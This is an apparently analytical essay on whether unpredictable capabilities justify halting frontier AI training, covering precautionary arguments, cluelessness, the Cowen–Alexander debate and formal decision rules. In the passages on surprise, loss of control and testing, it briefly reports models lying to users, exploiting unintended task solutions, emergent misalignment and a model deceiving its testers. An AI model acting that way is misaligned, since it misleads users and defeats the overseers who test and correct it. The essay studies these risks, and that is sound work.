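The difficulty Manson raised is general. *Great Uncertainty About Small Things* (Hansson, 2005), an article on nanotechnology, defines a mere possibility argument as one that draws a conclusion only from the fact that an action can have a certain consequence. The negative form is "A can lead to B; B should not happen; so we should not do A". People can construct an unlimited number of these arguments because causes and effects are connected in such complex ways. For example, almost any action could provoke a conflict that ends in war.

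Some mere possibility arguments are nevertheless good. Hansson imagines a visitor to an arms factory who puts a newly made pistol to his head and is about to pull the trigger for fun. Someone warns him that it could be loaded. There is no reason to think it is, but he should still listen. I think the case is so clear partly because we know exactly how a loaded pistol kills, and partly because he loses nothing by putting it down. When the worry is an unspecified ability, we don't know how it would do harm, and we do lose something by stopping the training run.

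Acting on every such warning would be a mistake. *The Epistemology of Technological Risk* (Hansson, 2005) gives the example of polywater, a supposed new form of water. In 1969 the journal *Nature* printed a letter warning that polywater might spread, replace all the natural water on Earth and destroy all life. Polywater turned out not to exist, but we might still not know that if scientists had obeyed the warning and not repeated the experiments.

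He also argues that worries about unknown dangers are sometimes rational. Suppose somebody proposes releasing a genetically altered earthworm that would eventually replace the common one, and scientists have answered every specific worry about it. It would still be reasonable to object that the new worm might have bad effects nobody has thought of. Hansson offers four informal criteria for separating such cases from polywater. They are meant to support judgement rather than replace it.

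**Asymmetry of uncertainty.** Hansson argues that unknown dangers should be taken seriously only if one option involves more uncertainty than the other, though this asymmetry is not enough by itself. Releasing a new species of earthworm meets the condition because it involves much more uncertainty than not releasing it. A second bridge between Sweden and Denmark does not, since building it or deciding not to could each lead to a nuclear war through some unforeseeable chain of events. Frontier training seems to meet the condition if all developers would stop together, because the world would then continue with systems people already know something about. It is less clear whether the condition is met when one developer stops alone. If its rivals will soon train similar models, much of the uncertainty will remain whatever it does, and its absence will add some more.

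Unknown dangers come mainly from new and untested things. Physicists once worried that a more powerful particle accelerator might create a form of matter that would consume the Earth. They dismissed the fear because particles from space with at least as much energy already strike the planet constantly. AI developers have no comparable evidence about a model more capable than any before it. But novelty comes in degrees, and a slightly larger model trained by a familiar method gives less reason to fear unknown dangers.

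**Unlimited spread in space and time.** An action's unknown effects are less urgent if we know they will stay within a certain place or period. A model's reach is limited while it remains securely isolated, but if anyone can download its weights, people can copy it indefinitely and nobody can recall every copy. This criterion therefore supports tight control over access, and it supports stopping the training itself only when the developer cannot contain the model.

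**Interference with complex systems.** Hansson adds interference with complex systems in balance, such as ecosystems. For AI, plausible counterparts are economies and computer networks. Vredenburgh draws on Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who describes risks that accumulate as AI spreads through connected institutions and weakens them, until some shock brings them down. The analogy is to the banking system, which can look robust for years while it loses resilience. Most of this danger comes from widespread use of AI, so training a model does not yet cause it.

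A training run for a much more capable model with access to outside networks meets these criteria, while a run for a modest, isolated model largely does not, even though the developer might be equally unable to forecast both. The criteria therefore give a reason to worry about some unpredictable models, but that reason is what the model is and where it can act, not its unpredictability.

### Safeguards that are too weak

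The safeguard argument is that good safeguards may not be enough to handle an unpredictable model, because the developer has to choose them before it knows what they must withstand. It uses a forecast of the model's capabilities to decide how well to isolate the machines, how closely to monitor the model and which outputs to block. If the forecast is too low, the safeguards will be too weak, and the developer may discover this only when they fail.

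The costs of error are unequal, and a short calculation shows what follows. Let the company from the first section measure protection on the same scale as ability, so that protection at level *s* is enough for a model that succeeds at the network test up to *s* per cent of the time. Each point of unnecessary protection costs *k*, and each point of missing protection costs *h*. Let *F*(*s*) be the probability that the model's ability turns out to be below *s*. Raising *s* slightly wastes money with probability *F*(*s*) and prevents damage with probability 1 − *F*(*s*). The company should keep raising it until the two balance:

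*kF*(*s*) = *h*(1 − *F*(*s*)), or *F*(*s*) = *h*/(*h* + *k*)

If missing protection is 99 times as bad as unnecessary protection, the company should prepare for the 99th percentile of its forecast. If it forecasts a success rate between 40 and 45 per cent, with every value equally likely, it should prepare for about 45 per cent. If the forecast is likewise spread evenly between 5 and 80 per cent, it should prepare for about 79 per cent, even though both forecasts have the same midpoint.

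So a poor forecast justifies stronger protection, and the company has to stop only if it can't provide that protection. How much protection is justified also depends on *h*, the damage from missing protection, which the width of the forecast doesn't determine. For translation, *h* would be close to zero, and the same wide forecast would justify almost no protection.

The calculation is also too optimistic in some ways. Under deep uncertainty, the company couldn't defend the assumption that every value in the range is equally likely. If it has several layers of protection, it might also overestimate their combined strength. Hansson gives the example of two safety valves that each have a one in 500 chance of failing in a year. If the failures are independent, both valves will fail in the same year only once in 250,000 years. But bad maintenance or extreme heat could disable both. Similarly,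 a single underestimate of a model's ability could leave every layer too weak.

The argument is strongest for abilities and behaviour that nobody has anticipated. A company that expected its fine-tuned model to write insecure code, as in the experiment by Betley and colleagues, might have inspected the code carefully and never checked the model's answers about other subjects. Only a general safeguard, such as isolation, protects against unanticipated abilities and behaviour. If a developer has no general safeguard it can rely on, and has reason to think that a failure would be severe, unpredictability becomes an important part of a good argument for stopping.

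### Overshooting the danger point

The overshoot argument is about when to stop. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt progress towards AI that is substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Their employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, considers such AI likely to be catastrophic. They argue that governments shouldn't wait and pause later because nobody can reliably predict when AI systems will develop dangerous capabilities. Since overshooting could be catastrophic, they conclude that limits on AI development should be conservative.

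Scher and colleagues propose banning training runs that use more than 10²⁴ operations and requiring approval and monitoring for those above 10²². These limits are low enough to rule out a run like the one that trained DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, which by their figures used about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. A fixed limit also loosens over time, because better algorithms reduce the computation needed for a given ability. They estimate that the computation needed falls by a factor of three each year, so in three years a run at the limit could match one that would need 27 times as much computation today. For this reason, they would also restrict some AI research.

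Stopping too late would be hard to correct. If a trained model can cause a catastrophe when people use it, governments would have to control its use as well as further training, which would require more invasive measures. A model that can do much of AI research by itself might also find better algorithms, which would make limits on hardware less effective. Scher and colleagues therefore want to stop before anyone has trained a dangerous system, rather than rely on catching it afterwards.

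A precise forecast would allow training to continue until just before the danger point, so unpredictability is a reason for a larger safety margin. But the reason for having a limit at all is the belief that a danger point lies ahead, and for that Scher and colleagues rely on other evidence. They cite a 2023 survey whose respondents included people who had published at leading AI conferences. In it, 38 per cent of respondents gave at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform humans at every task. They also argue that nobody knows how to make such an AI safe, though they say they don't fully defend this claim. A critic who rejects that claim can accept everything they say about prediction and still see no reason to stop.

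Taken alone, the argument also gives no obvious place to set a limit on training compute. If the danger point could be anywhere, a limit of 10²³ operations would be safer than 10²⁴, and 10²² would be safer still. A natural way to decide how low the limit should go is to look at existing models, which people have used widely without a catastrophe of the kind at issue. But this relies on evidence about safety, which unpredictability alone does not provide.

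The conclusion is also about what governments should do together. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the leading Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Their argument doesn't show that a single developer must stop when its rivals continue.

### Surprise and loss of control

Another argument is that if a system surprises its makers, they do not control it, and a powerful system that nobody controls is dangerous. In its letter, the Future of Life Institute suggested this link between unpredictability and danger by complaining about prediction and control together.

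However, the ability to predict something and the ability to control it don't always go together. The programmer of a strong chess program can't predict its moves but can set the rules it plays by and switch it off. Meteorologists can predict a hurricane's path but can't change it. When a developer asks a model to prove a theorem and it unexpectedly succeeds, the developer is surprised but hasn't lost control of the model in any ordinary sense.

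Surprising behaviour is more worrying than surprising ability. Developers control a model's behaviour to the extent that training produces what they intended, so an unintended result is some evidence that their control is incomplete. Emergent misalignment is an example, though the researchers weren't trying to prevent it. A fault that persists despite developers' attempts to remove it is stronger evidence.

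Scher and colleagues list several such faults. People can still fairly easily write prompts that produce outputs developers have tried to block. Models, especially reasoning models, still exploit unintended solutions to tasks and lie to users, despite developers' best efforts. But someone could confidently predict that the next model will have some of these faults too, and that forecast would not restore control.

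Unpredictability and poor control may have a common cause. Scher and colleagues argue that the way a model's weights work together remains effectively opaque, so nobody can say with certainty how a model will act in a situation unlike its training, or adjust its weights by hand to give it a chosen goal. If they are right, surprising behavior reflects a lack of understanding that also makes the model hard to control, which gives developers a reason to investigate. To establish a duty to stop, someone would also have to show that the model is powerful enough to do serious harm and that ordinary restraints won't hold it.

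Only Jonas's rule in its most absolute form and the catastrophe principle come close to justifying a halt on unpredictability alone, and both forbid far too much. The more convincing arguments combine unpredictability with evidence about the severity of the harm, the weakness of the safeguards or the faults of existing models. They support the rule-out ground better than the unpredictability ground, because a developer could answer them by showing that it had ruled out the danger, even if its forecasts remained poor.

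### Amodei's reply about the dice

In November 2026, Amodei argued that the danger from AI depends on what developers and governments do, rejecting the idea that building it is like rolling "a set of grim cosmic dice" with a fixed probability of disaster. In Amodei's view, developers can reduce misuse by adding safeguards and testing them. They can reduce the chance of losing control by training models carefully, examining how they work inside and holding them back when something looks wrong. Well-built AI could also help defend against AI that others built carelessly. Amodei accepts that the risk will never be zero, but thinks the right choices can make it very small.

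In the earlier calculation, this makes *p* depend on the method of development. Besides finishing a run as planned or stopping it, the developer can finish it more carefully. This is a good objection to the premise that stopping is the only adequate precaution, and also to treating an estimate of the danger under present practices as a fixed fact about AI.

It works less well against the safeguard argument, because a developer has to know which precautions will work on a model whose abilities it can't forecast. Holding a model back when something looks wrong helps only if the danger is visible in time. And one developer's precautions don't bind its competitors, which is partly why Amodei also proposes legislation on testing, outside evaluators and the pace of development.

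Deep uncertainty also makes it harder to show that precautions are sufficient. If careful methods cut the danger tenfold, the defensible estimates would run from one in ten million to one in 200, and the upper end would still be five times the one-in-a-thousand threshold. To bring the whole range below that threshold, the precautions would have to cut the danger more than fiftyfold, and the developer would need some way to show that they had.

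## The symmetry objection: surprises may be good

Amodei answers the worry about surprises by saying that developers can make bad ones less likely. A more basic answer is that many surprises aren't bad. GPT-3's unexpected ability to add three-digit numbers harmed nobody, and mathematicians could use the groundbreaking mathematics that an OpenAI model unexpectedly began to produce. If developers can't forecast what a model will do, it might as easily help cure a disease as help create one.

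The symmetry objection can take three forms. Evidential symmetry is the claim that when we know nothing about a surprise, the good and bad possibilities cancel, so our ignorance favours neither stopping nor continuing. The forgone-benefits objection is that unforeseen abilities could save lives, so stopping could also lead to deaths. The counter-catastrophe objection is that stopping could itself lead to disaster, so a rule against risking disaster would forbid both stopping and continuing.

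Only evidential symmetry is a claim about ignorance. Forgone benefits and disasters caused by a halt are claims about the world, and they belong in the earlier calculation, where finishing a run was better than stopping if *p* < *B*/(*B* + *L*). Forgone benefits are already there, as *B*. If stopping also has a chance *r* of a catastrophe of the same size, finishing is better when

*p* < (*B* + *rL*)/(*B* + *L*)

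If the loss from a catastrophe is 999 times the model's benefit, a 1 per cent chance that stopping causes a catastrophe raises the threshold for stopping from a 0.1 per cent risk to about 1.1 per cent. When the possible loss is this large, even a small danger from stopping matters far more than the model's ordinary benefits.

### When unknown effects cancel

Philosophers call the general problem cluelessness. In 2000, James Lenman argued that we are ignorant of nearly all the consequences of our actions, and that consequentialism, which judges actions by their consequences, therefore can't guide us. Even trivial acts have large effects in the long run. Hilary Greaves, in *Cluelessness* (2016), gives the example of helping an old lady across the road. This delays other people by a few seconds, which affects when some of them conceive a child, and so which child they have. Everything that child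 does is partly a result of helping the old lady.

Large numbers of unforeseen effects don't add up to roughly nothing. Suppose each of *n* independent effects makes the world one unit better or one unit worse, with equal probability. The average distance of the total from zero grows with the square root of *n*, from about 8 units for 100 effects to about 80 for 10,000.

Greaves argues that unforeseeable effects cancel out in expected value. For every story in which helping an old lady across the road leads to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, there is an equally plausible one in which leaving her at the kerb does. If we give both stories the same probability, they don't affect the comparison between helping and not helping. *Consequentialism and Cluelessness*, an Effective Altruism Forum post with the same title as Lenman's paper, similarly replies that high stakes that nobody can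 foresee don't undermine ordinary judgements of expected value.

This reasoning relies on the principle of indifference, under which two possibilities get equal probability when our evidence favours neither. Without restrictions, the principle leads to contradictions. Suppose we know only that someone will take a book with a single-coloured cover from a shelf. Red gets a probability of one half if we divide the possibilities into red and not red, but one tenth if we divide them into ten colours. Lenman and many others therefore reject the principle. Greaves replies that some restricted version must be right, because we rely on it for coin tosses and medical trials, though she concedes that nobody has yet worked out the restrictions.

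Even if Greaves is right, her argument doesn't cover the surprises that worry people about AI. It compares two actions. If a surprise has value *V*, its contribution to the case for finishing a training run is

*V* × (chance of it if the run finishes − chance of it if the run stops)

If a distant hurricane depends on which way an engineer waves a hand, it is equally likely either way, so it gives no reason to prefer one wave over the other. But an unexpected talent for breaking into networks is more likely if the developer finishes the model than if the developer stops. Rivals training similar models reduce this difference but don't eliminate it. Anyone who argues that such surprises cancel out has to claim that a finished model's good and bad abilities are equally likely and equally important. Not knowing which abilities will appear isn't enough to establish such a substantial claim about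 AI.

Greaves calls a second type of case complex cluelessness. In these cases, we have some reasons to think that one action's unforeseen consequences would tend to be much better than the alternative's, other reasons to think the opposite, and no clear way to weigh these reasons. Her example is giving money for bednets that protect children from malaria. Charity evaluators count the deaths averted, but saving children also changes the size of the population for generations. There are serious arguments both that this is good and that it is bad. Unlike the two stories about the dictator, these arguments aren't mirror images, so we have no grounds to assume that they balance.

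Frontier training looks much more like the bednets case than the old lady case. Yim (2019), in *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited*, argues that the distinction between simple and complex cases fails and that cluelessness is a worse problem than Greaves believes. If Yim is right, evidential symmetry fails even in the simple cases.

Greaves tentatively explores the idea that, in complex cases, a rational person has a set of probabilities instead of a single one. The imagined developer was in this position when its defensible estimates of *p* fell on both sides of the threshold. A liberal rule forbids an option only if some alternative is better on every estimate in the set, so it permits both finishing and stopping. A restrictive rule forbids an option if any estimate makes an alternative better, so it forbids both. Neither rule favours stopping over finishing. Greaves also takes seriously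 the sceptical reply that people should settle on their best estimate and act on it.

### The exchange between Cowen and Alexander

The best-known dispute about what to infer from ignorance about AI took place in spring 2023. On 27 March, five days after the date on the Future of Life Institute's letter, the economist Tyler Cowen published *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* on his blog, Marginal Revolution. The Free Press later reprinted it as *There Is No Turning Back on AI*.

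Cowen argued that most living Americans have never experienced radical technological change and that AI was about to change that. He expected the good to considerably outweigh the bad, but thought nobody could predict the results beyond the short term. Nobody foresaw what the printing press would do, either. It made the scientific and industrial revolutions possible but also spread the writings of Lenin, Hitler and Mao, and anyone replaying history would still choose to have it.

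From this he concluded that people should not argue with predictions of human extinction on their own terms. He recommended "radical agnosticism" instead, the view that every specific scenario is unlikely, so extinction deserves no special attention. He thought intelligent people talked themselves into pessimism because destruction is easy to describe, whereas a good future depends on many things fitting together in ways that are hard to imagine. The longer they reasoned about the future from scratch, the gloomier they got. He still supported work on making AI safe, and had funded some, but he advised people to "take the plunge".

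The blogger Scott Alexander replied in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (2023). He reduced Cowen's argument to the claim that because we have no idea how this will go, it will be fine, and he called this the Safe Uncertainty Fallacy. He put the chance that AI would cause human extinction at 33 per cent, so he thought a good outcome more likely than not, but he objected that Cowen had given no reason to expect one.

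Alexander then tried three better versions of the argument. One was that very few things have ever threatened to kill everyone, so we should assume AI won't until someone gives a strong argument that it will. Alexander responded with the example of astronomers spotting a hundred-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth. We have no record of earlier starships, but nobody would find that reassuring. For AI, people can choose whichever record suits them. None of the hundred or so major inventions since the start of agriculture has wiped out humanity, which suggests a risk near zero. But a more intelligent species has evolved from an earlier human-like one about a dozen times, and by Alexander's account the newcomers wiped out their predecessors each time, which suggests a risk near 100 per cent.

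In another version of the objection, extinction is one of a hundred possible outcomes, so its probability is 1 per cent. But someone could make that probability as small as they liked by listing more harmless outcomes, such as the aliens being scientists, missionaries or traders. This is the same problem as with the coloured books. It also undermines Cowen's claim that all scenarios are distant. If everyone dies in 40 of a hundred equally likely scenarios, each scenario is unlikely but the chance of extinction is 40 per cent.

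The remaining version is that we should treat anything unproven as having no chance of being true. Alexander compared it to the early days of COVID-19, when doctors said there was no evidence that the virus spread between people. Nobody had studied this yet, so there was no evidence against it either.

These replies succeed against the passages Alexander quotes, but he leaves out an important part of Cowen's essay. Cowen imagined a reader asking him whether he would board a plane if he were radically uncertain that it could land. He answered that nobody could stay on the ground, because American power was under strain and technology was changing, so the calm of recent decades would end anyway. The question was whether people would get anything in return for the upheaval. He argued that AI could bring immense benefits, help with other threats to humanity and prolong American leadership. Waiting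 might let China develop it first, and he thought no international agreement was possible.

This argument compares two dangerous options, so it doesn't commit the Safe Uncertainty Fallacy. But it conflicts with radical agnosticism, because someone who can't predict the medium-term effects of AI can't be confident that it will prolong American leadership. And even if upheaval is coming anyway, AI might make it more dangerous, so there is still reason to check for evidence that AI itself is dangerous.

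Some readers took Cowen to be defending a policy instead of a forecast. They understood him to mean that free societies have prospered by letting people try new things without knowing the results, and should keep doing so. On this reading he doesn't need a probability of extinction. But the policy's record comes from technologies such as the printing press, and the disagreement is largely about whether AI resembles them. In a podcast that May, which he announced in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk*, Cowen emphasized the burden of proof. He argued that people who expect AI to destroy humanity need to make a more convincing case, and that they are too willing to reduce freedom and empower the state because of a risk that is far from certain. This is close to requiring evidence of danger before stopping training. It is a reasonable view about when a state may use force, but it doesn't show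 that the risk is small.

### Stopping because we know nothing

The argument "We know nothing about this model, so we must stop" has the same premise as the Safe Uncertainty Fallacy but the opposite conclusion. The premise supports neither conclusion, because one could argue equally well that we know nothing about what will happen if we stop, so we must not stop.

Real uncertainty should moderate people's views. If people learn that their reasons for an estimate were poor, someone who put the chance of catastrophe at 1 per cent should usually become more worried, and someone who put it at 99 per cent should become less worried. How far they should move depends on what they believed before they considered those reasons.

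Alexander says that if we are totally uncertain about a statement, such as whether the nonsense words "bloxors" and "greeblic" go together in "bloxors are greeblic", we should give it a probability of 50 per cent, and anyone with a different figure must have a specific case for it. This works for nonsense but doesn't work well for AI, because the result depends on how we divide up the future. If we divide it into extinction and survival, extinction gets a probability of one half, but if we divide it into extinction, decline, stagnation and prosperity, it gets one quarter. Alexander rightly objected to treating a hundred scenarios about the aliens as equally likely, and treating two as equally likely has the same defect. His own estimate of 33 per cent rests on his views about AI, as he acknowledges, rather than on total ignorance.

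The rule-out ground avoids this mistake because it requires more than ignorance. A developer that stops because it can't exclude an 80 per cent success rate at breaking into networks has named a danger and has some idea of how it would do harm. Someone could reply that the model might be equally good at repairing networks, but that too is a claim about a particular ability, so people could look for evidence on both sides.

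### Whether AI surprises are evenly balanced

Even when we can't foresee a particular surprise, we may know something about surprises of its kind. Burch-Brown (2014), in *Clues for Consequentialists*, uses this idea against Lenman. She argues on statistical grounds that some patterns of action tend to have better consequences than others, so we can have good reason to follow them even though we don't know their distant effects.

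We can apply this to AI by looking at how earlier surprises turned out. Models' unexpected skill at arithmetic was harmless, and step-by-step prompting made them more useful. Emergent misalignment was unwelcome, though it appeared in an experiment and taught researchers something. This record is fairly reassuring, but it comes from weaker models, whose mistakes people could usually correct. It may also be unrepresentative, since companies advertise useful abilities and researchers publish alarming ones. We therefore have to consider what causes surprises and what happens after they appear.

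One reason for pessimism is that unplanned changes to a working system often damage it. Picture the present state of the system as a point in space, and its best possible state as another point at a distance *d*. A change of length *x* in a random direction is an improvement only if it ends closer to the best point. In three dimensions, for changes no longer than 2*d*, the chance of that is

½ × (1 − *x*/2*d*)

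In 1930 the biologist R. A. Fisher used a geometric model to explain why small mutations are more likely than large ones to benefit an organism. He treated the organism as a point in space at distance *d* from the best possible point, and a mutation as a move in a random direction. In three dimensions, a tiny move has almost an even chance of bringing the organism closer to the best point, a move of length *d* has a 25 per cent chance, and a move of 2*d* or more has none. If AI surprises were like mutations, small ones would be almost as likely to help as to harm, and large ones would mostly be harmful.

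However, a new ability differs from a random push because people decide what to do with it, and they can abandon many of the uses that go badly. Much also depends on how well things already work. A large unplanned change to an electricity grid would probably make it worse, because grids work well. There is more room for a lucky improvement in treatments for many cancers, where *d* is large because current treatments work badly. The pessimistic argument is therefore strongest for surprises that affect well-functioning systems before anyone can intervene.

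Developers reward the outputs they want during reinforcement learning, so new abilities are more likely to be useful than randomly chosen ones would be. But training can reward only what developers measure, and it can also produce behaviour that nobody selected, as with emergent misalignment. It can even favour bad surprises, because if a model finds a way to cheat on a task and the scoring system misses it, training rewards the cheating.

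Developers can also test a finished model and hold it back. Suppose good and bad surprises are equally likely, a good one is worth *G* and a bad one costs *H*. If the developer catches a share *s* of the bad ones in time, the expected value of a surprise is

½*G* − ½(1 − *s*)*H*

When *G* and *H* are equal and the developer catches nothing, the expected value of a surprise is zero, as evidential symmetry implies. If the developer catches 90 per cent of bad surprises, the expected value rises to 0.45*G*. With that catch rate, surprises are worth having on average until the harm is ten times as large as the benefit. This is a good argument for testing, and for developers who test well it makes continuing more attractive. But it assumes that the worst surprises are as easy to catch as the mild ones. A model that deceives its testers would be much harder to catch, and a bad surprise during training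 might cause harm before the tests began. The formula also weighs harms and benefits equally, which some decision rules reject.

Some surprises can't be sorted into good and bad, because the same ability can serve both attack and defence. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) write in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* that by March 2026 Anthropic had "stumbled upon" nation-state-level hacking ability in its model Mythos. They describe Project Glasswing, which the company announced in April, as an attempt to forestall a cybersecurity crisis. A model that finds flaws in software is useful to both attackers and defenders.

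Whether such an ability makes people safer depends heavily on who gets it first. Suppose a network has 100 flaws and the model can find 90 of them. If the defenders get the model first and repair all 90, an attacker who later uses the same model will find none of those flaws left. If both sides get it on the same day and repairs take a month, the attacker starts with 90 ways in. A developer can give the defenders a head start only if it discovers the ability before publishing the weights.

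Treating new abilities as a balanced lottery between good and bad is misleading, because a developer can influence the odds by choosing which systems the model can reach, how thoroughly to test it and who gets access first. The developer can make many of these choices without knowing which abilities will appear. If it chooses badly, the general possibility of good surprises doesn't excuse the risk.

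### What a halt gives up

The forgone-benefits objection doesn't require good surprises to balance bad ones. Suppose a disease kills 600,000 people a year and a finished model would let researchers cut those deaths by a tenth. Each year of delay would lead to 60,000 more deaths, and a two-week halt to about 2,300. These deaths would be as real as those from an accident, even though nobody could identify the victims, so a developer has to include them in any honest comparison.

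The benefit lost by cancelling a training run depends on what would otherwise happen. If a rival's model would lead to the same treatment three months later, cancelling the run would delay the treatment by three months. A benefit also has to be somewhat foreseeable before anyone can estimate it. Someone who invokes wholly unforeseen cures hasn't said how likely or how large the effect would be, and neither has someone who invokes wholly unforeseen weapons.

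Some advocates of continuing think the losses from a halt would be enormous. The LessWrong post *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (wolajacy, 2026) argues that never developing superintelligence would be worse than a moderate risk to humanity's existence, and reverses the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book to "if no one builds it, everyone dies". It also predicts that a pause would probably become a long slump. On this view, AI's rapid progress depends on heavy investment that sustains itself while investors remain confident. If a pause frightened them, the money would be hard to bring back, and progress would depend on the slow improvement of computer chips.

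The conclusion of this argument can depend heavily on the size of the imagined benefit. If stopping is safe and the benefit is as large as the loss, the original calculation lets the developer accept a chance of catastrophe of up to 50 per cent. If the benefit is nine times as large, the limit is 90 per cent. An unlimited benefit would justify almost any gamble, just as an unlimited loss would forbid almost any action. Anyone who distrusts arguments from speculative catastrophes should therefore be equally suspicious of this one. Dan Hendrycks (2026) warns in *Suicidal Compassion* that some utilitarians at AI companies imagine a universe filled with blissful AIs and might risk human extinction to achieve it.

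Katja Grace, who has surveyed AI researchers about extinction, argues in *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026) that the stakes of stopping AI too much are tiny compared with those of stopping it too little, and that a halt would be unlikely to last for an extremely long time. She compares people who fear a permanent halt to someone on fire who doesn't want anyone to put out the flames in case they can never get warm again. The comparison assumes that the danger is already obvious, which her opponents deny. But it shows that the forgone-benefits objection depends heavily on whether people could have the benefits later. Even if they could, some people who needed the benefits sooner would die during the delay.

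### When stopping could cause a disaster

Manson objected to the catastrophe principle on the grounds that precautions can lead to catastrophe too. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, extends this objection to ordinary regulation. He criticises strong versions of the precautionary principle, which require regulation even when nobody can show that an activity is likely to do significant harm. He argues that in the cases where people want to use such a rule, both regulating and doing nothing create risks, so the rule forbids every option and "leads in no direction at all". In *The Paralyzing Principle*, he grants that the principle might do some good by drawing attention to neglected problems, as a kind of regulatory insurance.

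This objection is decisive against a rule that forbids any action with a possible catastrophic result, but it doesn't show that the options are equally dangerous. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the demand for precaution grew partly out of cases such as asbestos, where regulators disregarded possible harm until scientists had proved it, often too late to prevent severe damage. Regulating asbestos sooner would also have had costs and risks, but we can still judge that waiting was worse. In the calculation with two dangers, knowing that *r* exists isn't enough to choose between the options, so we have to ask how large it is and how a halt would lead to disaster.

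Opponents of a pause argued in 2023 that it could backfire. They said that safety researchers learn by testing their ideas on real models, so a pause would leave them studying systems too weak to teach them much. Researchers had no such models before GPT-3, and the opponents claimed that much of their theoretical work from before then had aged badly. They also argued that a national pause would push development towards countries and illegal laboratories that cared less about safety, and that a global pause would need enforcement so powerful that it might lead to permanent tyranny.

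The argument about research is weaker now than it was then, if Amodei is right that researchers can learn much more from current models. Displacement, a problem that Scher and colleagues acknowledged, is still a serious objection to a halt by one company or country. The danger of tyranny would depend on enforcement. It is relevant to a worldwide ban that inspectors police for decades, but hardly relevant to a company that suspends its own training run.

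Opponents also warned of a hardware overhang. If chips keep improving during a pause, developers can suddenly train much stronger models when it ends, and safety researchers will have little time to adapt. The opponents assumed that performance for a given price doubles every 2.5 years. At that rate, the same money would buy 16 times the performance after ten years and 256 times after twenty, but only about 15 per cent more after six months and 1 per cent more after two weeks. Ideas and unused computing power can also accumulate, as gw suggested they had at OpenAI. Even so, an overhang is mainly an objection to long pauses that end abruptly.

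This objection is hard to combine with wolajacy's. A hardware overhang leads to a dangerous burst of progress after the pause, because developers have more computing power and the money to use it, whereas a collapse in investment removes that money and leads to a long stagnation. Either could follow a pause, but each makes the other less likely, so a critic can't count both at full strength. This is a good example of complex cluelessness about stopping, because the two predictions rest on different views of how investors behave and aren't mirror images of each other.

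The design of a halt can also reduce its dangers. Scott Alexander, who had attacked Cowen's argument for going ahead with AI, criticised unilateral pauses in *Against SURA* (2026). Evidently, rejecting the Safe Uncertainty Fallacy doesn't commit anyone to stopping alone. Geoffrey Irving replied in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026) that Alexander's conclusions don't hold for better plans. Irving defends a plan in which a leading company stops its frontier training and moves its staff to safety research and products. The company resumes training if the pause doesn't lead others to stop.

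A conditional pause would limit how far a more reckless rival could get ahead, and the company wouldn't have to dismiss experienced staff. Its weak point is the decision to resume, because the company would have to judge whether its pause had made any difference, and a competitor might slow down without announcing it, or announce a pause and keep training. Irving concedes that companies don't usually act on such ambiguous evidence, and concludes that they wouldn't necessarily accept a conditional pause more readily than a simple one.

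## Whether a possible catastrophe breaks the symmetry

Many people feel that a possible catastrophe should count for more than an equally uncertain benefit. One reason is that the catastrophe would be a much larger loss than the benefit would be a gain. Expected value already accounts for this, since a large *L* lowers the chance of catastrophe that a developer can accept. A more controversial reason is that when nobody knows the odds, bad possibilities deserve extra weight even if the good ones are just as large. This requires a different decision rule, and its effect is clearest in a gamble whose best and worst outcomes are the same size.

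### Four rules and one gamble

Suppose a developer can stop a training run, which yields 0, or finish it. Finishing yields −1,000 with probability *p*, +1,000 with probability *q*, and +10 otherwise. The evidence is consistent with any values of *p* and *q* between 0.001 and 0.05. In the formulas below, *f* is an option, *s* is a scenario, *P*(*s*) is the probability of *s*, and *u*(*f*, *s*) is the value of the outcome of *f* in *s*.

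The general formula for expected value, which the earlier calculations used, is:

*EV*(*f*) = Σ *P*(*s*) · *u*(*f*, *s*)

The expected value of training is −1,000*p* + 1,000*q* + 10(1 − *p* − *q*). If *p* = *q*, the catastrophe and the great benefit cancel, leaving 10(1 − 2*p*), which is between 9 and 10. Training then has the higher expected value because of the modest benefit in the ordinary case.

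Maximin ignores probabilities and picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad:

*M*(*f*) = min *u*(*f*, *s*), taken over all scenarios

The worst outcome of training is −1,000 and the worst outcome of stopping is 0, so maximin favours stopping.

The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed a less pessimistic rule in 1951. According to the blog post *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020), he meant it for cases where the evidence is too sparse to support any probabilities. It takes a weighted average of the best and worst outcomes:

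*H*(*f*) = α · max *u*(*f*, *s*) + (1 − α) · min *u*(*f*, *s*)

The weight α measures optimism. At α = 0 the rule is the same as maximin, and at α = 1 only the best outcome counts. Training scores 2,000α − 1,000, so the rule favours training if α is above one half.

Maxmin expected utility, which the economists Gilboa and Schmeidler put on a formal footing in 1989, uses a set *C* of probability assignments. It calculates an option's expected value under each assignment and keeps the lowest:

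*V*(*f*) = min Σ *P*(*s*) · *u*(*f*, *s*), taken over every *P* in *C*

Training has its lowest value when *p* = 0.05 and *q* = 0.001. That value is −50 + 1 + 9.49, or about −39.5, so the rule favours stopping.

| Rule | Training | Stopping | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value, with *p* = *q* | 9 to 10 | 0 | Train |
| Maximin | −1,000 | 0 | Stop |
| Hurwicz | 2,000α − 1,000 | 0 | Train if α is above ½ |
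| Maxmin expected utility | −39.5 | 0 | Stop |

Maxmin expected utility reduces to expected value when *C* contains a single probability assignment, and to maximin when *C* contains every possible assignment, including one that makes the worst outcome certain.

Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that anyone whose preferences meet certain conditions must choose as if using this rule with some set of probabilities. One condition is uncertainty aversion. Suppose an urn contains red and black balls in unknown proportions, and you win a prize if you correctly name the colour of the next ball drawn. You might be indifferent between red and black but prefer to let a fair coin choose, because that gives you an even chance of winning whatever the urn contains. Uncertainty aversion allows this preference and excludes the opposite one.

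The theorem shows that maxmin expected utility is a coherent way to choose, but not that everyone ought to be averse to uncertainty. It also derives the set *C* from a person's choices, so a developer can't use it to decide which probabilities to put in the set.

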